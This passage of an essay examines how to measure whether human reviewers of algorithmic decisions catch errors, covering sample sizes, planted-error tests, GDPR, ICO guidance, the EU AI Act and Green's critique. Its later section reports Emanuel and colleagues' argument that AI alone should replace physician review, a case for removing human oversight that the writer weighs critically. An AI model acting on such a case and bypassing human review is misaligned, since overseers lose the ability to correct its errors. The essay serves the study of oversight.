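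| Show a regulator that reviewers can and do correct it | Capture rate, with a record of each review | Planted errors for "can", a sample of ordinary work for "do" | Review may help through phone calls while reviewers correct nothing |

### Rare, severe errors

The first row of the table assumes that a trial can detect the effect. Often it can't when review exists to stop something rare and terrible, such as an algorithm that wrongly cuts off a family's entire income. Suppose this happens to 1 claim in 10,000 and review halves the rate to 0.5. The usual formula for the number of claims per arm is

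n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005 are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The sum in square brackets is about 0.00015 and the squared difference is 0.0000000025, so n is about 7.85 × 60,000, or 470,000 claims in each arm. Even then, the comparison would be based on about 47 severe errors in one arm and 24 in the other. If these errors aren't discovered in some other way, a panel would also have to search 940,000 claims for them.

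In a trial with 10,000 claims per arm, the agency would expect a single severe error in the automated-only arm. If it found none in either arm, it would learn almost nothing about whether its caseworkers can stop such an error.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes far fewer cases because there is no need to wait for severe errors to occur. If caseworkers catch about half of 200 planted errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. But because the errors are planted, the test doesn't measure how often severe errors occur, and it measures only one part of what review does.

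Alertness is the hardest part to reproduce. Caseworkers who see 200 severe errors in a month know to look for them, whereas in ordinary work a caseworker might see one in several years. To keep the natural rate of 1 in 10,000, the agency would have to spread its 200 planted errors across 2 million claims, the sample size that planting was meant to avoid. As a compromise, it could plant errors sparsely over a long period without announcing the number. The measured detection rate would probably still be an upper limit, since planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones.

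The agency can combine the two methods. A trial of ordinary size measures the burdens of review well, since late payments are common, and the planted test gives a rough upper limit on how often review prevents severe errors, which are rare. In the invented trial, review delayed 300 correct payments per 10,000 claims and took 2,500 hours. If caseworkers catch half of the severe errors, then for every 20,000 claims review prevents one severe error and some ordinary ones, but delays 600 correct payments and takes 5,000 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the severe error is and whether a less burdensome safeguard exists, such as a rule that the algorithm may never stop a payment entirely.

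### What the GDPR asks

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the article still covers a decision if the human review is only a token one.

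The test under Article 22 is whether a person took a real part in the decision, so an organisation with excellent automated decisions can fail it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under that article and a related duty to inform people (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), software deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and no human took part. Press accounts disagree about whether the period at issue began in 2018 or 2020. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says that it will appeal, that it ended the two practices in 2021 and 2022, and that its current policies include human reviews. A trial showing that the software treated honest drivers better than human reviewers did would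 not have rebutted the finding. A capture rate would, however, be informative about Uber's claim about its current policies.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026 organisations there may automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter conditions when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Much therefore depends on what counts as human involvement, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March, gives the most detailed current answer. It lists five criteria. The person should

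- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the result;
- be able to influence that result;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply the criteria to every decision about an individual before the organisation puts it into effect. The draft says ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The ICO had not finalised this guidance by 13 November 2026, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, which its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform.

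### Whether either measure shows compliance

Having caseworkers review only the flagged quarter of claims removes more errors per hour than having them review every claim, and a total effect would favour that policy. But on the ICO's reading, the other 7,500 decisions are solely automated, and the agency would need to give those claimants the safeguards for such decisions.

The agency might also consider paying everyone immediately and checking afterwards. That would remove the delays that made review look harmful at day 30 and keep most of the corrections. But the caseworker would then get involved only after the agency had applied the decision, which is too late to count as meaningful involvement in it. A policy with a better total effect can therefore be further from the review the guidance describes.

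A capture rate comes closer, since reviewers who catch errors evidently have the authority and the understanding to change a decision, but it is still an average. In the variant where caseworkers approved 500 flagged claims unread, their capture rate on flagged claims was 60 percent, even though those 500 claimants had no human decision. If the algorithm made no errors, the capture rate would be undefined even if every caseworker had read every file with care. Neither measure replaces the record the ICO asks for of how the human took part.

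A capture rate is most useful where an organisation claims more oversight than it has. In its findings on recruitment, the ICO reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but could not consistently show how they stopped busy hiring managers from relying on the scores. An employer could plant strong applications among the low scorers and count how many its managers pick out. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and only 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and a test like this could show how many errors the checks catch.

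The law also affects whether an agency can run the trial. Decisions in the automated-only arm are solely automated and have legal effects, so the agency needs an Article 22 exception in the EU and must provide the required safeguards in the UK. Claimants in that arm may then ask for a person to intervene, so the trial will estimate the effect of routine review compared with an algorithm plus review on request.

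### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that decide on public benefits or assess creditworthiness. It mainly requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

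These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Planted errors are a fairly good test of the oversight Article 14 requires. A provider could give ordinary caseworkers its real interface and count how many wrong outputs they recognise and reverse. A low capture rate would be strong evidence that people cannot effectively oversee the system in that form, though the article sets no pass mark and a high rate would not prove compliance with the rest of it. The total effect measures whether review reduces harm, which is the article's aim. But if the algorithm rarely causes harm, the effect could be small even when overseers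 have everything the article requires.

### Whether people can provide the oversight

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and asked whether evidence supported them. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular decision, so he is studying the same kind of review as the benefits agency's.

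Green starts from the finding that people overseeing algorithms defer to wrong advice and override good advice. London police overseeing a live face recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release people. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it has sometimes led people to trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. Green sees an underlying mismatch in this oversight. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

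Green argues that if oversight doesn't work, policies requiring it make matters worse by making algorithms that agencies should not use seem respectable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they kept their discretion, and it upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a decision has no purpose. Human reviewers also take the blame for algorithms' errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he and the vendors had chosen the system.

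Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When judges override recommendations and detain more people, the detention rate shows that they are stricter than the algorithm, but selective labels hide whether they are wrong. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. More recent experiments, with students who adjusted a model's predictions and law students who checked court files, also had mixed results. So it is too strong to claim in general that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green's default assumption, that oversight is ineffective until someone shows otherwise, seems right to me only as a rule about who has the burden of proof. The agency should have that burden because it chose the algorithm and holds the data.

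Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision at all, show by experiment that the planned oversight works, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. He would not respond to bad results by letting the algorithm decide alone. The errors that reviewers catch and introduce in such experiments are direct evidence on his first claim. If reviewers in real offices, at real workloads, regularly caught more errors than they introduced and left people better off, that claim would be much weaker. Neither measure tests his second claim, that oversight policies provide cover for bad algorithms. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether agencies adopt worse systems when they can promise a human reviewer, and who is held responsible for the mistakes.

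### Whether AI should act alone

In medicine, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three colleagues draw the conclusion that Green avoids. They argued in JAMA on 17 August 2026 that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors or doctors with AI in five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. The article's opening, which appears on the site of Khosla Ventures, a co-author's investment firm, as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, adds that humans who step in to correct AI errors are likely to worsen the AI's performance.

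According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Collaboration improved results when humans outperformed the model and worsened them when the model outperformed humans. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92 percent, while physicians using it reached 76 percent. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

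The logic behind the claim is easy to reproduce for a review policy. Let e be the algorithm's error rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

capture rate × e > introduced-error rate × (1 − e).

The benefits caseworkers catch 60 percent of errors and spoil 2.4 percent of correct decisions, so they help as long as the algorithm is wrong on more than about 3.8 percent of claims. If the algorithm were wrong on 1 percent of claims, they would have to spoil fewer than 0.6 percent of correct decisions to help. If it were wrong on 1 in 10,000, they would have to spoil fewer than about 6 in 100,000. Reviewers therefore need to become much more reluctant to intervene as algorithms improve, but they may not. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and a doctor who catches a missed heart attack but also orders several needless blood tests has still done some good.

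The evidence supports the conclusion only indirectly. Most of it comes from written cases and simulated patients, and consulting a chatbot while working out a diagnosis is different from reviewing a finished decision that the physician may overrule. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports an experiment in which AI alone scored 87 percent. Doctors with AI scored 85 percent when they consulted it before forming their own view and 82 percent when they consulted it after. The differences between AI alone and the assisted doctors were not significant. Two of the four JAMA authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. However, many of the tested models are out of date, so the studies may understate what current AI can do.

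In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that most of these studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test, and that improving such steps has often failed to improve patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial of an AI tool as an example. That trial had no arm in which AI acted alone, so it is a reason for caution about Emanuel's evidence rather than evidence against his prediction.

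A randomized comparison of patients' outcomes under AI alone and under AI with physician review would provide the most direct evidence on the dispute. Worse outcomes under review would support Emanuel and colleagues for that task and that form of review, and better outcomes would count against them. If physicians caught many severe errors and introduced few, that would cast doubt on Emanuel and colleagues' sweeping claim that correction degrades performance, even before a study had enough patients to measure the effect on health.

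### Reasons for review that neither measure captures

Some people would want a human involved whatever such a trial found. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because this is health care for people. Prasad, a physician who finds the JAMA argument plausible, answers that patients' need for a human touch does not mean the human must be a specialist, since a nurse might provide it better. Comforting patients and checking are separate functions, and a policy could offer either without the other.

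The right to be heard is harder to measure. A claimant whom the algorithm correctly refuses still has an interest in explaining her circumstances to someone who could decide otherwise. In the table of caught and introduced errors, her decision counts as correct both before and after review, so the review appears to have achieved nothing. An agency could survey claimants in both arms about whether anyone had listened to them and use their answers as another outcome. The average response would be useful for designing the service, but a good average does not make up for refusing a hearing to someone entitled to one.

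Better evidence on this point would be the share of people asking for a human reviewer who reached one with authority to change the decision, and how long they waited. Green notes that a right to request review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. An agency that relied on requests alone would therefore also want to know which affected people never make one.

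Accountability can also be a reason for review, because somebody should arguably answer for a decision that changes a person's life. This can go wrong, as it did in the Detroit case, when the reviewer has to answer for a system that others chose. Whether review makes anyone accountable depends on whether the person who signs the decision had the time and power to change it, and whether the people who bought the algorithm also have to explain its errors. An agency can show both from its staffing records and contracts, without a lottery or a panel.
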